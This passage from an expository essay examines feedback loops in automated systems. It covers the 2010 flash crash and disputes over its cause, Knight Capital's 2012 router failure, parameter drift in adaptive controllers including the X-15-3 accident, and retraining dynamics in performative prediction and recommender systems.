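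Kirilenko and colleagues could see trades, but not the programs or the orders that never led to a trade, so a steady pattern across 16 accounts doesn't rule out that one of them was learning or that somebody was adjusting its settings by hand. The evidence for a fixed rule is strongest for the fund company's selling program, because the regulators published the rule. Some of the Market Makers who changed course may have used programs with built-in limits, and others may have switched their programs off.

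### Disputes over the cause

The big sale cannot fully explain the crash, because the program had sold less than half of its contracts by the time of the pause and kept selling while prices recovered. A full explanation must also account for why the buyers disappeared at about 2:45 and why they came back.

In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (2019), Albert Menkveld and Bart Zhou Yueshen suggest that the links between markets broke when traders stopped the arbitrage that normally keeps an asset at the same price everywhere. Without that arbitrage, a seller can reach only the buyers in one market. In his summary for INSEAD Knowledge, *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen says that prices in different markets drifted apart just before the crash, and that the stocks where this happened first were the first to crash. At the worst point, the E-mini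 was on offer for over 1% less than buyers were bidding for SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. Anyone able to trade in both could have profited by buying the E-mini and selling SPY, but the gap stayed open. Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that it cost the fund company between $98.6 million and $229.8 million.

Their timing evidence is useful, but they call it suggestive. Arbitrageurs may have stopped because prices were already moving too fast to trust, in which case the broken link was an early symptom. Aldrich and colleagues offer a possible reason for such distrust. From about the time the crash began, reports of SPY trades reached the public data feed with growing delays. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the feed began to label those trades as late, and prices started to recover immediately afterwards. This happened shortly after the five-second pause, so it is hard to say whether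 the pause or the labels brought the buyers back. Aldrich and colleagues call their own hypothesis preliminary, and allow that the pause may have been necessary but not sufficient.

According to a third explanation, the trouble began much earlier. Intermediaries lose money when they trade with better-informed traders, and economists call a stream of orders from such traders toxic. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2010), in *The Microstructure of the ‘Flash Crash’*, estimated toxicity from the imbalance between buying and selling, measured over equal amounts of trading volume instead of equal periods of time. They reported that toxicity rose in the hours and days before the crash, and argued that the crash might not have happened if the intermediaries had stayed in the market.

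In *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, Andersen and Bondarenko calculated that VPIN reached its record high after the crash, and found that it predicted short-run price swings poorly. Easley and colleagues replied in a 2014 rejoinder that this criticism addressed a method they don't advocate. Exchanges would need this dispute settled before relying on VPIN, since a measure that peaks after a crash can't warn of it. Whichever side is right, VPIN does not explain why the buyers returned within minutes.

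The US government later also blamed a trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from his home in west London. In a *Plea Agreement* with the Department of Justice (2016), he admitted to spoofing, which means placing orders he intended to cancel. One of his programs typically placed five large sell orders a little above the best price on offer. Whenever the best price moved, the program shifted the orders to keep them the same distance away, usually within half a second, so that nobody was likely to accept them. To other traders, the orders looked like a sign of heavy selling to come. Some sold, the price dipped, and Sarao bought. He used this program about 14 times on 6 May, and while it ran, its orders averaged more than 20% of the sell side of the order book.

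In a settlement the CFTC announced in November 2016, Sarao admitted manipulating the E-mini's price on at least 12 days, including 6 May. A judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

Causing a crash takes much more than moving a price, though. Sarao ran the same program on 4 and 5 May, and no crash followed. Aldrich and colleagues examined the complete E-mini order book and found that sell orders as far from the best price as his had almost no relationship with later price movements. They think it highly unlikely that he caused the crash, but they can't exclude it, because some programs may have been monitoring the order book for that kind of imbalance. Their own explanation, which is close to the regulators', is that a very large sale was carried out in an especially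 disruptive way in a nervous market. A simulation they built on those lines produces a similar crash.

Sarao was strategic in the strict sense, since he chose his orders to provoke a reaction from other traders, many of whom relied on programs. His own program was reactive and only kept his orders away from the moving price. A program with a fixed rule is vulnerable to anyone who works out the rule. Eisen noticed this on Amazon, where he and his friends could predict a seller's next price to five significant digits and soon began discussing how to exploit this.

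### Knight Capital and tight coupling

On 1 August 2012 the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes, and the cause is hardly disputed. Knight used a router, a program that splits a customer's "parent" order into small "child" orders and sends them to the exchanges. The SEC, in *SEC Charges Knight Capital With Violations of Market Access Rule* (2013), said that Knight had left an old, unused function in the router and then installed new code incorrectly. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a case brief by Feldman, reports that a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the servers and that no one checked. The old function had originally stopped sending child orders when the parent order was filled, but Knight had moved that feature and never retested the code.

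When the market opened, the server kept sending orders for shares it had already bought or sold. By the SEC's count, 212 small customer orders led to over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 trades a second. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owed about $3.15 billion of others. While looking for the fault, its engineers made things worse by removing the new code from the servers where it was working properly.

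At Knight, stable behaviour failed because people changed the machine after the tests. Either careful control of software versions or a cap on the total value of the router's orders would have prevented this. Nobody has identified a comparable missing file for 6 May 2010. The parts whose rules are public did what their owners had specified, as in the chemical reactor that Leveson describes.

Min and Borch (2021), in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, explain failures like these with a theory from the sociologist Charles Perrow. Perrow argued in the 1980s that some technologies will produce large accidents however well people run them, because they combine tight coupling with complex interactions. In a tightly coupled system, each step sets off the next so quickly that people have little time to intervene. In a system with complex interactions, the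 parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. Min and Borch conclude from 189 interviews and fieldwork at a trading firm that automated markets have both properties.

Knight's router was tightly coupled too, so tight coupling doesn't distinguish the two disasters. Its engineers couldn't find the fault in 45 minutes, which was long enough for the losses to threaten the firm. The disasters differ in how their parts interacted. At Knight, the missing code led directly to the loss. In the flash crash, prices fell through a feedback loop involving the fund company's program, intermediaries willing to hold only small positions, arbitrageurs and probably a late data feed.

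The Amazon sellers' pricing programs were about as loosely coupled as automated trading can be. Each round of price changes took a day, nobody had to buy the book, and either seller could have corrected the price at any time for free. The price still rose to $23 million. This suggests that the rules determine whether a feedback loop runs away, while coupling determines how much damage it does before someone stops it.

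The pause on 6 May fits this reading. It halted a tightly coupled market for five seconds without changing the programs' rules, and prices reversed at once. This is only modest support, because it happened once and there is a rival explanation involving the data feed.

Perrow's theory is weaker at predicting when an accident will happen. Aldrich and colleagues compared the day of the crash with 9 August 2011, when traders were similarly nervous and the exchange handled more messages than on any previous day. Prices followed much the same path for most of the hour they compared, but the market didn't crash in 2011. Perrow's theory treats both markets as accident-prone, so it can't explain why only one crashed. Their simulation is a little more specific because it ties the risk to the ratio of fast traders who use up waiting orders to slower ones who trade on what they think a company is worth.

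### Later crashes

Kirilenko and colleagues remark that the flash crash looked like an isolated event for some years. Then, on 15 October 2014, the price of US government bonds, one of the most heavily traded assets in the world, rose sharply and fell back within about twelve minutes, with no news to explain it. On 7 October 2016, the pound lost about 9% against the dollar in early Asian trading and soon recovered most of it. Outsiders can't tell whether the programs in these two events were reactive or learning, because trading firms keep their code secret. Aldrich and colleagues describe the same obstacle for the 2010 crash.

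The mechanism is easier to see in the cryptocurrency crash of 10 October 2025, because much of the forced selling followed published rules. Crypto exchanges let customers bet with borrowed money. A customer who puts up $1,000 to hold $10,000 of bitcoin loses the whole stake if the price falls by 10%, so the exchange's program sells the bitcoin shortly before that point. Each sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next, as in the loop that Danielsson and Shin described, except that the exchange sells and the customer has no say.

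That day, President Trump announced an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Bitcoin fell by more than a tenth, smaller currencies fell much further, and within about 24 hours the exchanges had closed some $19 billion of customers' bets. When the losses grew too large, several exchanges used a last resort called auto-deleveraging, in which a program also closes winning bets. Some customers had bet on one currency's rise and another's fall so that the two bets would offset each other, but the program closed the winning bet and left them with the losing one.

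Unlike the 2010 crash, this one began with real news, and prices did not return to their old level within the hour. The programs that sold were reactive, applying thresholds that the exchanges had set in advance. A threshold could be sensible for one customer, but the thresholds became dangerous when thousands of customers reached theirs together.

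## Controllers that change their own settings

The programs in these crashes followed the same rules throughout. Engineers also build controllers that change their own rules, mostly because the system they control changes. An aircraft's tail surfaces turn it sharply in dense air and barely at all at the edge of space, so an autopilot setting that works at one altitude is wrong at another. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces the field of adaptive control to this problem in the 1950s.

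Many adaptive controllers add two parts to an ordinary feedback loop. An identifier estimates the plant by comparing the controller's signals with the plant's responses. A calculator then works out which settings would suit the estimated plant, and the loop uses them. Both parts keep working while the machine is in use.

Such a system has three time scales. In an aircraft, the loop might recover from a gust in a second, identification might need a minute of data for a good estimate, and the plant (the aircraft itself) might take an hour to become noticeably lighter as it burns fuel. Designers rely on these time scales being far apart. If identification becomes as fast as the loop, the identifier measures swings that its own last adjustment caused. If the plant changes as fast as identification works, the estimates are always out of date.

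### The MIT rule

The best-known early method is the MIT rule, which Whitaker and colleagues published in 1958. Suppose a motor should settle at a position proportional to a constant command R. The desired position is y_m = k_m·R, where the designer chooses k_m, and the actual position is y_p. The controller multiplies the command by an adjustable setting k before passing it to the motor. The motor responds according to

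y_p″ + a·y_p′ + b·y_p = k_p·k·R

where each prime marks a rate of change, and a and b describe the motor's friction and springiness. The motor's own gain, k_p, is the factor by which it multiplies its input. Nobody knows its exact value, so nobody can calculate the right k in advance.

The rule treats ½(y_p − y_m)² as a cost and moves k downhill, at a speed proportional to the slope:

dk/dt = −γ·(y_p − y_m)·(∂y_p/∂k)

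Here γ sets the speed, and the last factor is the amount by which the position changes when k changes a little. Once the motor has settled, y_p equals k_p·k·R/b, so that factor is k_p·R/b. This is a fixed multiple of y_m, and the designer can absorb the unknown multiple into a single constant g, provided its sign is known. The result is the MIT rule:

dk/dt = −g·(y_p − y_m)·y_m

The controller lowers k if the motor turns too far and raises it if the motor doesn't turn far enough. This method relies on the motor having settled, but a real motor is still responding to the last change in k when the next one arrives.

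A case adapted from Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, shows the consequence. Differentiating the motor's equation once and substituting the MIT rule for dk/dt gives an equation for the error x = y_p − y_m:

x‴ + a·x″ + b·x′ + g·k_m·k_p·R²·x = 0

By a standard test for equations of this type, the error dies away if g·k_m·k_p·R² is less than ab and grows if it is greater. If a = 2, b = 3 and all three gains are 1, the limit is R² = 6. With a command of size 2, R² is 4 and the swings halve about every four seconds, but with a command of size 3, R² is 9 and they double about every four seconds.

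An engineer who tried commands of 1 and 2 would conclude that the controller works. That conclusion would be sound if k were fixed, because doubling the command would just double the motor's response. With the MIT rule, a larger command also speeds up the adaptation. If the motor responded instantly, k would approach its correct value at the rate g·k_m·k_p·R²/b. The condition for stability is that this rate stays below the parameter a, which governs how quickly the motor's own swings die out. The larger command makes identification about as fast as the loop.

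Annaswamy and Fradkov write that engineers soon found that the rule could be unstable, especially when the lag between measuring the error and adjusting the settings was long enough. From the 1960s, researchers replaced it with rules based on the work of the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. To design such a rule, researchers look for a quantity, similar to energy, that combines the tracking error with the error in the settings, and then choose a rule that never lets this quantity increase. By the end of the 1970s, they had proved that whole families of adaptive controllers were stable.

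### Why good control can lead to bad estimates

Those proofs establish more about the output than about the settings. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) shows this for a controller that uses a neural network. The energy-like quantity falls only while there is a tracking error. Once that error is zero, the settings can stay wrong. If the network's model is slightly imperfect, the settings can drift indefinitely while the tracking error remains bounded.

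Drift of this kind can cause what Anderson calls bursting. Take a simpler plant,

y′ + c·y = b·u

where u is the input from the controller. The designer wants the output y to close any gap to a target r at a rate d, and so uses the control law

u = [d·r − (d − ĉ)·y] / b̂

where b̂ and ĉ are the identifier's estimates of b and c. If the estimates are correct, the output obeys y′ = d·(r − y), as intended.

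Now suppose the output has been on target for a long time. Nothing is changing, so y′ is zero and c·y = b·u. The measurements therefore reveal only the ratio b/c. Someone who knows that a heater at half power keeps a room steady has the same difficulty, since a strong heater in a draughty room and a weak heater in a snug one would look alike. Any pair of estimates with the right ratio fits the data perfectly, and for any such pair the controlled system obeys

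y′ = (b·d/b̂)·(r − y)

Engineers call −b·d/b̂ the closed-loop pole. Errors shrink if it is negative and grow if it is positive. With b = c = 1 and d = 5, the estimates below all fit the steady data.

| Estimates (b̂, ĉ) | Closed-loop pole | What happens to a small error |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −5 | It shrinks at the intended rate |
| (0.5, 0.5) | −10 | It shrinks twice as fast |
| (−0.5, −0.5) | +10 | It grows |

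Bursting begins with a quiet period. The estimates start near (1, 1) and the output stays on target. Measurement noise then moves the estimates along the line where b̂ equals ĉ, and nothing in the data corrects this drift. The output remains on target as long as b̂ is positive, so it gives an operator no warning. As b̂ approaches zero, the controller reacts more and more strongly to small errors, and real equipment would probably misbehave even before b̂ changed sign. Once the pole is positive, the next small disturbance grows and the output starts to swing.

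The swings end the burst because they make y′ nonzero, so the data now depend on b and c separately. The identifier finds values near (1, 1), the controller settles the plant, and the drift starts again. A plant like this might run well for a week, oscillate, and recover before anyone works out why, and an engineer who inspected the controller afterwards would find the settings correct.

The independent-environment assumption also fails here, because the identifier learns from a plant that the controller is steadying. Annaswamy and Fradkov report that the Soviet researcher Alexander Feldbaum described the resulting conflict in 1960. He argued that a controller facing an uncertain plant must combine probing, which improves its estimates, with caution, which keeps the plant steady. These aims conflict because too much probing disturbs the plant, while too much caution leaves the identifier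 with too little information to improve its estimates.

### The dispute over unmodelled dynamics

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues at MIT challenged the stability proofs more directly in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1983). The proofs assumed that designers knew how complicated the plant was, even if they didn't know its constants. Rohrs and colleagues objected that every physical system has fast behaviour that its model leaves out, and is subject to disturbances nobody can remove, such as hum from the electricity supply.

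In the simulation, a controller designed for a plant with only one simple lag ran a plant that also had two faster, well-damped modes. The command stayed constant at 2, while a disturbance of size 0.5 acted on the output at a little over one cycle a second. The output seemed to settle into a steady ripple, but one of the controller's two settings drifted until the system became unstable. A constant disturbance had the same effect, though it had to be much larger to act in a similar time.

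The setting drifts because the adjustment rule multiplies the error by signals measured from the plant, and both contain the disturbance. The square of a sine wave is never negative and averages half the square of the wave's amplitude, so the setting keeps moving in the same direction. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to instability varies inversely with the square of the disturbance remaining in the output, so halving that remainder quadruples the time. They concluded that even a tiny disturbance would destabilise the system if it lasted long enough.

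Rohrs and colleagues also found that the command could cause instability more quickly. When the command oscillated at about two and a half cycles a second, the plant's response lagged by half a cycle, so corrections pushed in the wrong direction and the swings grew. A slightly larger command at half that frequency caused no instability. Designers could avoid this problem by restricting the commands, but they could not choose the disturbances. The researchers concluded that existing adaptive algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other methods unless someone fixed these faults.

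Anderson describes the Rohrs example as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms. He agrees that practitioners have had good reason to distrust adaptive control, but treats it as one of several failures that researchers can explain and prevent. Much of the explanation is the same as for bursting. A constant command gives the identifier information about only one combination of the two settings, so the disturbance can move the settings in ways that leave that combination unchanged.

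Rohrs and colleagues were right about the algorithms of the time. Annaswamy and Fradkov, who are sympathetic to the field, say that neither the MIT rule nor the early Lyapunov-based rules could cope reliably with disturbances and unmodelled dynamics. But the conclusion doesn't extend to every adaptive controller, because later designs changed the conditions that produced the drift. Anderson also cautions that an identified model is valid only for a limited range of controllers. A model that fits well under the present settings may be badly wrong under very different ones, so the calculator can cause instability by acting on a model that fits all the data so far.

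### Three ways to limit drift

One remedy is persistent excitation, which means keeping the plant moving in enough different ways for the data to determine every unknown constant. In the bursting example, the unknowns b and c multiply the measured values u and −y. Write those two values as a vector φ. The data are persistently exciting if there is a length of time T and a positive number α such that, over every window of length T,

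∫ φ·φᵀ dt ≥ α·I

where I is the identity matrix. Roughly, φ must keep pointing in different directions. When the output is steady, φ always points the same way and the condition fails.

Engineers usually meet the condition by adding a deliberate probing signal to the input, but this disturbs a plant they want to keep steady. *Asymptotically Vanishing Excitation Without Loss of Parameter Convergence* (2026) proposes a signal that fades as the estimates improve. The estimates could not converge if the signal faded too soon, so the method makes it fade more slowly than the uncertainty. The controller therefore learns more slowly than it would with constant probing. The method suits a plant whose constants stay the same, because the controller would need fresh probing if they kept changing.

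Another remedy is to separate the time scales by adapting slowly. In the motor example, a smaller g raises the largest safe command. But the controller then takes longer to adjust to sudden damage, one of the situations where people most want adaptation.

The third remedy is to stop adapting when the data are uninformative. Paredes Salazar and Goel (2026), in *Performance-based Adaptation Termination for Preventing Parameter Drift in Adaptive Vibration Suppression*, tested this on a beam fixed at one end, with a controller that learned to cancel the vibration at the tip. When they let it continue adapting after it had succeeded, its settings gradually drifted and the vibration returned. They then added a rule that freezes the settings whenever a running average of recent vibration falls below a threshold. If z is the vibration measured at each step, the average is

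z_rms(new) = √[γ·z_rms(old)² + (1 − γ)·z²]

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight older measurements keep. An average is necessary because a vibrating beam passes through its resting position twice in every cycle, so a rule based on the latest measurement alone would keep stopping the adaptation too soon. With the freeze in place, the settings stayed bounded and the beam stayed quiet. If the vibration rises above the threshold again, adaptation resumes.

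Paredes Salazar and Goel list the drawbacks of other common methods. Engineers can confine the settings to a fixed range, but they have to know a suitable range in advance. They can add a term that continually pulls the settings back, but this can leave a small permanent error in the settings. The freeze also has a drawback, because someone has to choose the threshold. Researchers were still working on drift in 2026, which suggests that the theory has made it manageable but hasn't eliminated it.

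### The X-15 and its adaptive controller

The most serious accident in the history of adaptive flight control happened before most of this theory existed. It involved the X-15, an American rocket plane launched in midair from a B-52 bomber. The three X-15 aircraft made 199 flights between 1959 and 1968, reaching as high as 354,200 feet. Only the third, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller, the Honeywell MH-96.

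The MH-96 adjusted its gain, the strength of its reaction to an error, without a separate identifier. For each axis of motion, it raised the gain until the control surfaces began to tremble at the edge of instability, then lowered it just enough to keep the trembling small. In thin air, where the surfaces had little effect, the gain rose to its maximum. It was supposed to fall as the aircraft descended into denser air.

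According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the adaptive controller worked well in most respects. Pilots preferred the adaptive aircraft for flights out of the atmosphere because the controller damped oscillations early in re-entry. The controller also tolerated large changes to the aircraft. Engineers once coated one side of the tail with half an inch of experimental material, and this did not affect handling.

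The same tolerance hid information from pilots. They generally didn't notice when an electronic component failed in flight, because backup circuits, fail-safe monitors and the changing gain compensated for it. They also no longer felt the changes in handling that normally confirm the landing gear is down. Monitoring and repair depend on faults producing symptoms, and the controller and its backups suppressed some of them.

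NASA also found that the gain was often wrong. Slack in the mechanical linkages let it drift too high, and electrical noise or heavy use of the controls pushed it too low. On one flight, noise reduced it so much that the pilot stopped using the automatic system and operated the small control rockets by hand. During development, a sharp stick movement at high altitude could lower the gain enough to disconnect the rockets briefly, a problem engineers fixed by adding a filter. The pilot's corrections could therefore change the controller's later behaviour, even though it had no representation of a pilot, which makes it a small exception to the assumption that machines don't respond to being corrected.

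Very large commands could exceed the controller's electrical limits and mask the trembling that the gain changer relied on, so the gain went up when it should have gone down. On two flights this made the aircraft briefly uncontrollable in roll, because the pitch controller had used up all the available movement of the tail surfaces that controlled both pitch and roll.

### The loss of the X-15-3

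On 15 November 1967 Major Michael Adams took the X-15-3 on its 65th flight. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, gives the timeline. One minute after release, at about 90,000 feet, an electric motor in a wingtip experiment began to arc. The disturbance spread through the aircraft's electrical system and lasted nearly three minutes. Warning lights showed Adams that a flight computer and his instruments had malfunctioned. The aircraft began to drift slowly to the right. Ground controllers, whose own data had become erratic, told him that he was looking "real good".

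About three minutes into the flight, Adams switched to manual control of the rockets. Just under four minutes after release, he reported a spin, and half a minute later he came out of it upside down in a steep dive. Seven seconds after that, the MH-96 entered a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation, and drove the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds later, killing Adams.

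In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky treat the adaptive controller as central to their explanation. They modelled the aircraft and the MH-96 on a computer, and represented the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, dived and spun, and the controller's adaptive gain went into a limit cycle. They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller that had a stability proof and accounted for the limits of the control surfaces. With the same fault, the simulated aircraft completed its flight.

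This is good evidence that a better controller could have survived that fault. But the simulation doesn't fully support its designers' first conclusion, in *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System* (Dydek, 2007), that all of the programme's 200 or so flights would have been safe with a modern controller. The 80% loss was an assumption, chosen because the electrical disturbance could have caused it. The model also failed to reproduce two reported events, an excessive rocking of the wings and Adams's recovery from the spin. The simulation also replaced the pilot with an automatic controller, which can't misread an instrument. In a later version, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), the same three researchers wrote more cautiously that the interplay between controller and aircraft "might have led" to the crash.

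Misreading an instrument may have contributed to the accident. The main attitude display had two modes, one for most of the flight and one for occasional precise work. Barshi and colleagues say that Adams's responses after he took manual control fit those of a pilot reading the display in the wrong mode. They also say that, under an extremely high workload, he forgot to disengage the MH-96. Earlier investigators had suspected vertigo. Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* reports that the accident board recommended medical screening for it and a heading display for the control room. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation had affected his flying during the climb or the experiments.

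Dydek and colleagues begin their explanation with management, which had not required environmental tests of equipment it did not consider critical to flight. Arcing in an onboard experiment set off the accident, and the pilot had no reliable control while the arcing lasted. They think the aircraft could very likely have been saved if ground controllers had aborted the mission when the malfunctions became clear. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, also stress failures of electrical power, flight control and instruments, along with interactions between systems and design flaws in the pilot's interface. Their account of how the accident began is better supported, because they used reconstructed flight data, while Dydek and colleagues relied largely on radio transcripts for the order of events.

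The later analyses still find the MH-96 partly responsible for the accident. Barshi and colleagues attribute the final destruction of the aircraft to the system's limit cycle. They think Adams would probably have prevented this by switching the system off. Engineers already knew that it tended to oscillate near maximum gain. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* similarly describes the control system as contributing to an accident that began with an electrical fault.

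Adaptation helps to explain why the aircraft broke up in the dive, but it is much less clear that it caused the spin. A provably stable controller might have saved the aircraft at the end, but Adams would still have had failing instruments and an ambiguous display. Comparing the X-15-3 with the other two aircraft doesn't settle the question, because both its controller and its display differed from theirs. There is also no set of similar accidents to compare. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, describe this as the only aerospace flight accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control. The assumption that the system's parts are separable failed at least as clearly as the assumption that its behaviour is stable, since the accident began when a motor in a scientific experiment disrupted the flight systems.

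### Testing a controller that keeps changing

The stronger evidence against stable behaviour comes from the mathematics and from the X-15-3's ordinary flights. Engineers normally certify a flight controller by measuring its margins, the amounts of extra gain or delay it can take before it becomes unstable. Dydek points out that these tools apply to a controller whose settings have stopped changing, not to one that is still adapting. Adaptation tends to happen during complex manoeuvres, when the aircraft is most likely to meet large disturbances.

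Testing more often doesn't fully solve this. A bursting controller would pass a test on most days, and a motor controlled by the MIT rule would pass every test with small commands. Stricter control of software versions would have helped Knight Capital, but it doesn't help here because the settings change while the code stays the same. Engineers can instead restrict how the settings change, as NASA did in a later adaptive controller for its Space Launch System rocket, and regulators can set conditions for certifying systems that change themselves.

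These controllers were designed only to make an output follow a signal, but by changing their own settings to do so, they became different in use from the machines engineers had tested. During a high-altitude flight, the MH-96's gains rose to their maximum and came back down, but a technician who compared its circuits before and after the flight would have found them unchanged.

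## Recommender systems and the people they learn from

A recommender system chooses what to show each person from a pool of items far too large to browse. Like a self-tuning controller, it influences what it learns from. But nobody has reliable equations for how an audience behaves, whereas a controller's designer can write down equations for the plant.

On a video site, for example, a model predicts how long a visitor would watch each available video, and the site puts the videos with the longest predicted times at the top. People mostly watch what is near the top. The site records what they watch and skip, engineers retrain the model on those records, and the new model ranks the next day's videos.

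Suppose the site starts out showing slightly more gardening than chess, and a year later gardening makes up most of the viewing. This could have happened in at least three ways. The data may be biased, because the site has thousands of records of people watching gardening and very few for chess, so it keeps underrating chess even though tastes have not changed. The audience may have changed, because chess players left and gardeners joined. Or preferences may have changed, because people who had no interest in gardening developed one. The site's records could look similar in each case, but the remedies differ. Showing more chess would correct the biased data. It would not bring back the players who left, and it might or might not undo a change of taste.

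### When retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, set out a theory of this loop. A prediction is performative if it changes the outcome it predicts, as when a bank expects a borrower to default, charges a higher interest rate, and so makes default more likely. In ordinary machine learning, the training data come from a fixed distribution D. Perdomo and colleagues replace this with D(θ), a distribution that depends on θ, the settings of the model in use. Each round of retraining then picks

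θ(next) = the θ that minimises average error on data from D(θ(now))

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it helped to produce gives the same model back. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the sensitivity, the most the data can shift per unit of change in the settings. The strong convexity γ measures how steeply the error rises as the settings move away from their best values. The smoothness β limits how quickly the slope of the error changes when the settings or the data change. A steep error curve helps because the best settings then move only a little when the data shift.

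For example, a model might predict how many minutes people will spend on a video, and a higher prediction gives the video a better position. People then spend an average of 10 + s × (last prediction) minutes on it, where s is the strength of the feedback. For squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that s is below 1.

With s = 0.5, a model that starts at 10 minutes moves to 15, then 17.5, then 18.75, and settles at 20, where the prediction is exactly right because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. With s = 1.1, the predictions go from 10 to 21, 33.1 and 46.4, and pass 570 by the twentieth round. Nothing in the retraining would stop this growth, though on a real site it would stop somewhere because videos end and people need to sleep.

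Several papers from 2026 examine strong feedback. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that the condition for retraining to settle is easier to meet if only part of the data responds to the model. If a fifth of the data doesn't respond, a feedback strength of 1.1 is effectively 0.88, and retraining settles.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, adds a penalty for large predictions. In the example, each retrained prediction becomes

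(10 + s × last prediction) / (1 + δ)

where δ is the size of the penalty. For positive feedback, this settles whenever s is below 1 + δ, so a penalty just over 0.1 is enough to tame s = 1.1. The cost is accuracy. With δ = 0.2 the prediction settles at 100 minutes, while people actually watch for 120.

The penalty may not matter to a site that uses the predictions only to rank videos, because it lowers them all by the same proportion if the feedback is equally strong for every video. If the feedback is stronger for some videos than others, retraining can settle on the wrong order. Suppose video A would hold people for 10 minutes without promotion and has feedback strength s = 0.5, while video B would hold them for 12 minutes and has s = 0.2. Without a penalty, the predictions settle at 20 minutes for A and 15 for B, so A ranks first despite being less appealing, because promotion increases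 its viewing time more. With a penalty of δ = 2, they settle at 4 minutes for A and about 4.3 for B, so B correctly ranks first.

Hardt's model also distinguishes a change in the audience from a change in how people respond. If the deployed model changes only how often each kind of case appears, retraining gives the same predictions as before, provided that every kind still appears and the data are plentiful. Under these conditions, the predictions change only if people respond differently. A real site often doesn't meet these conditions, since it may have hardly any records for chess.

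Penalties do not solve the problem in general. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) warn that extra regularisation, such as Hardt's penalty, may eliminate the meaningful stable points. They also prove that just past the threshold, finding even an approximately stable model is as hard in the worst case as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which no efficient method is known. This holds even with squared error and data that shift linearly. The difficulty comes from many settings affecting one another, which the one-number example leaves out.

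Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid this obstacle by using a random mix of models instead of a single one. They show that if a learning method's average error approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight, a random mix of all the models it produces is stable, however people respond. Their example of a difficult response comes from Wisconsin schools, where pupils get extra help if their predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, so the actual graduation rate jumps at the cutoff. In an extreme case, everyone with a prediction below one half graduates and everyone above it does not. Simple retraining then alternates forever between predicting 0 and 1, while a mix of predictions just above and just below one half is very nearly stable.

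In all of these results, stability means that the model stays as it is, whether or not the people it learns from are better off.

### Models in which interests drift to extremes

The theory above treats the response to a model as fixed, so the same model always produces the same data. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) instead let a person's interests build up over time. Their simulated user has a level of interest μ in each of 100 items, and the system shows her five at a time. She clicks on an item with probability 1/(1 + e^−μ), which is one half when μ is zero. A click changes her interest in that item by a small amount d, and ignoring the item changes it by −d.

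When d is positive, higher interest leads to more clicks, which raise interest further. With d = 0.01 and μ = 1, she clicks 73% of the time, so her interest rises by about 0.005 on average each time the item appears. At μ = 3, she clicks 95% of the time, and the average rise is about 0.009. Interest that starts below zero tends to fall in the same way. Jiang and colleagues call the process degenerate if interests end up arbitrarily far from where they began, and they proved that this happens under mild conditions for any item the system keeps showing.

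A perfectly accurate recommender speeds this up. It always picks the five items she currently likes most, which she is also most likely to click, and each click raises her interest further. A less accurate system would sometimes show her something else, so it would reinforce her favourites less often. In the simulations, an accurate recommender drove interests to extremes faster than two standard learning methods that explore, and random choice was slowest. Every method except random choice soon narrowed to about five items.

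Exploration can slow the drift, but a small amount may not be enough. When Jiang and colleagues added a little noise to the perfect recommender, interests drifted faster, because chance turned up items with a larger d than the original favourites. Only larger amounts of noise slowed the drift. In a fixed pool, even random choice eventually leads to extremes, because some item must appear infinitely often, so the pool has to grow to prevent this. When it grew in proportion to time, all the methods stopped the drift except the perfectly accurate recommender and a variant that always chose the items with the largest d.

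These results depend heavily on the rule for clicks. If people tire of what they see often, d is negative and interest moves back towards zero. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2022) also object in *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* that Jiang and colleagues treat users and items as independent, whereas many recommenders learn from similar users and similar items.

In their own model, recommendations can narrow even though the user's taste doesn't change. The system sorts items into groups, remembers a user's last few choices, and recommends only from groups in that history. Someone whose last three films were action, comedy and action might choose action twice more. Comedy has then dropped out of the history, so the system stops recommending it. Users who accept every recommendation always end up with recommendations from a single group, while those who ignore the recommendations do not. This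 result follows almost directly from the assumption that the system never recommends items from outside the history, so it mainly shows how much the outcome depends on whether dropped groups can return.

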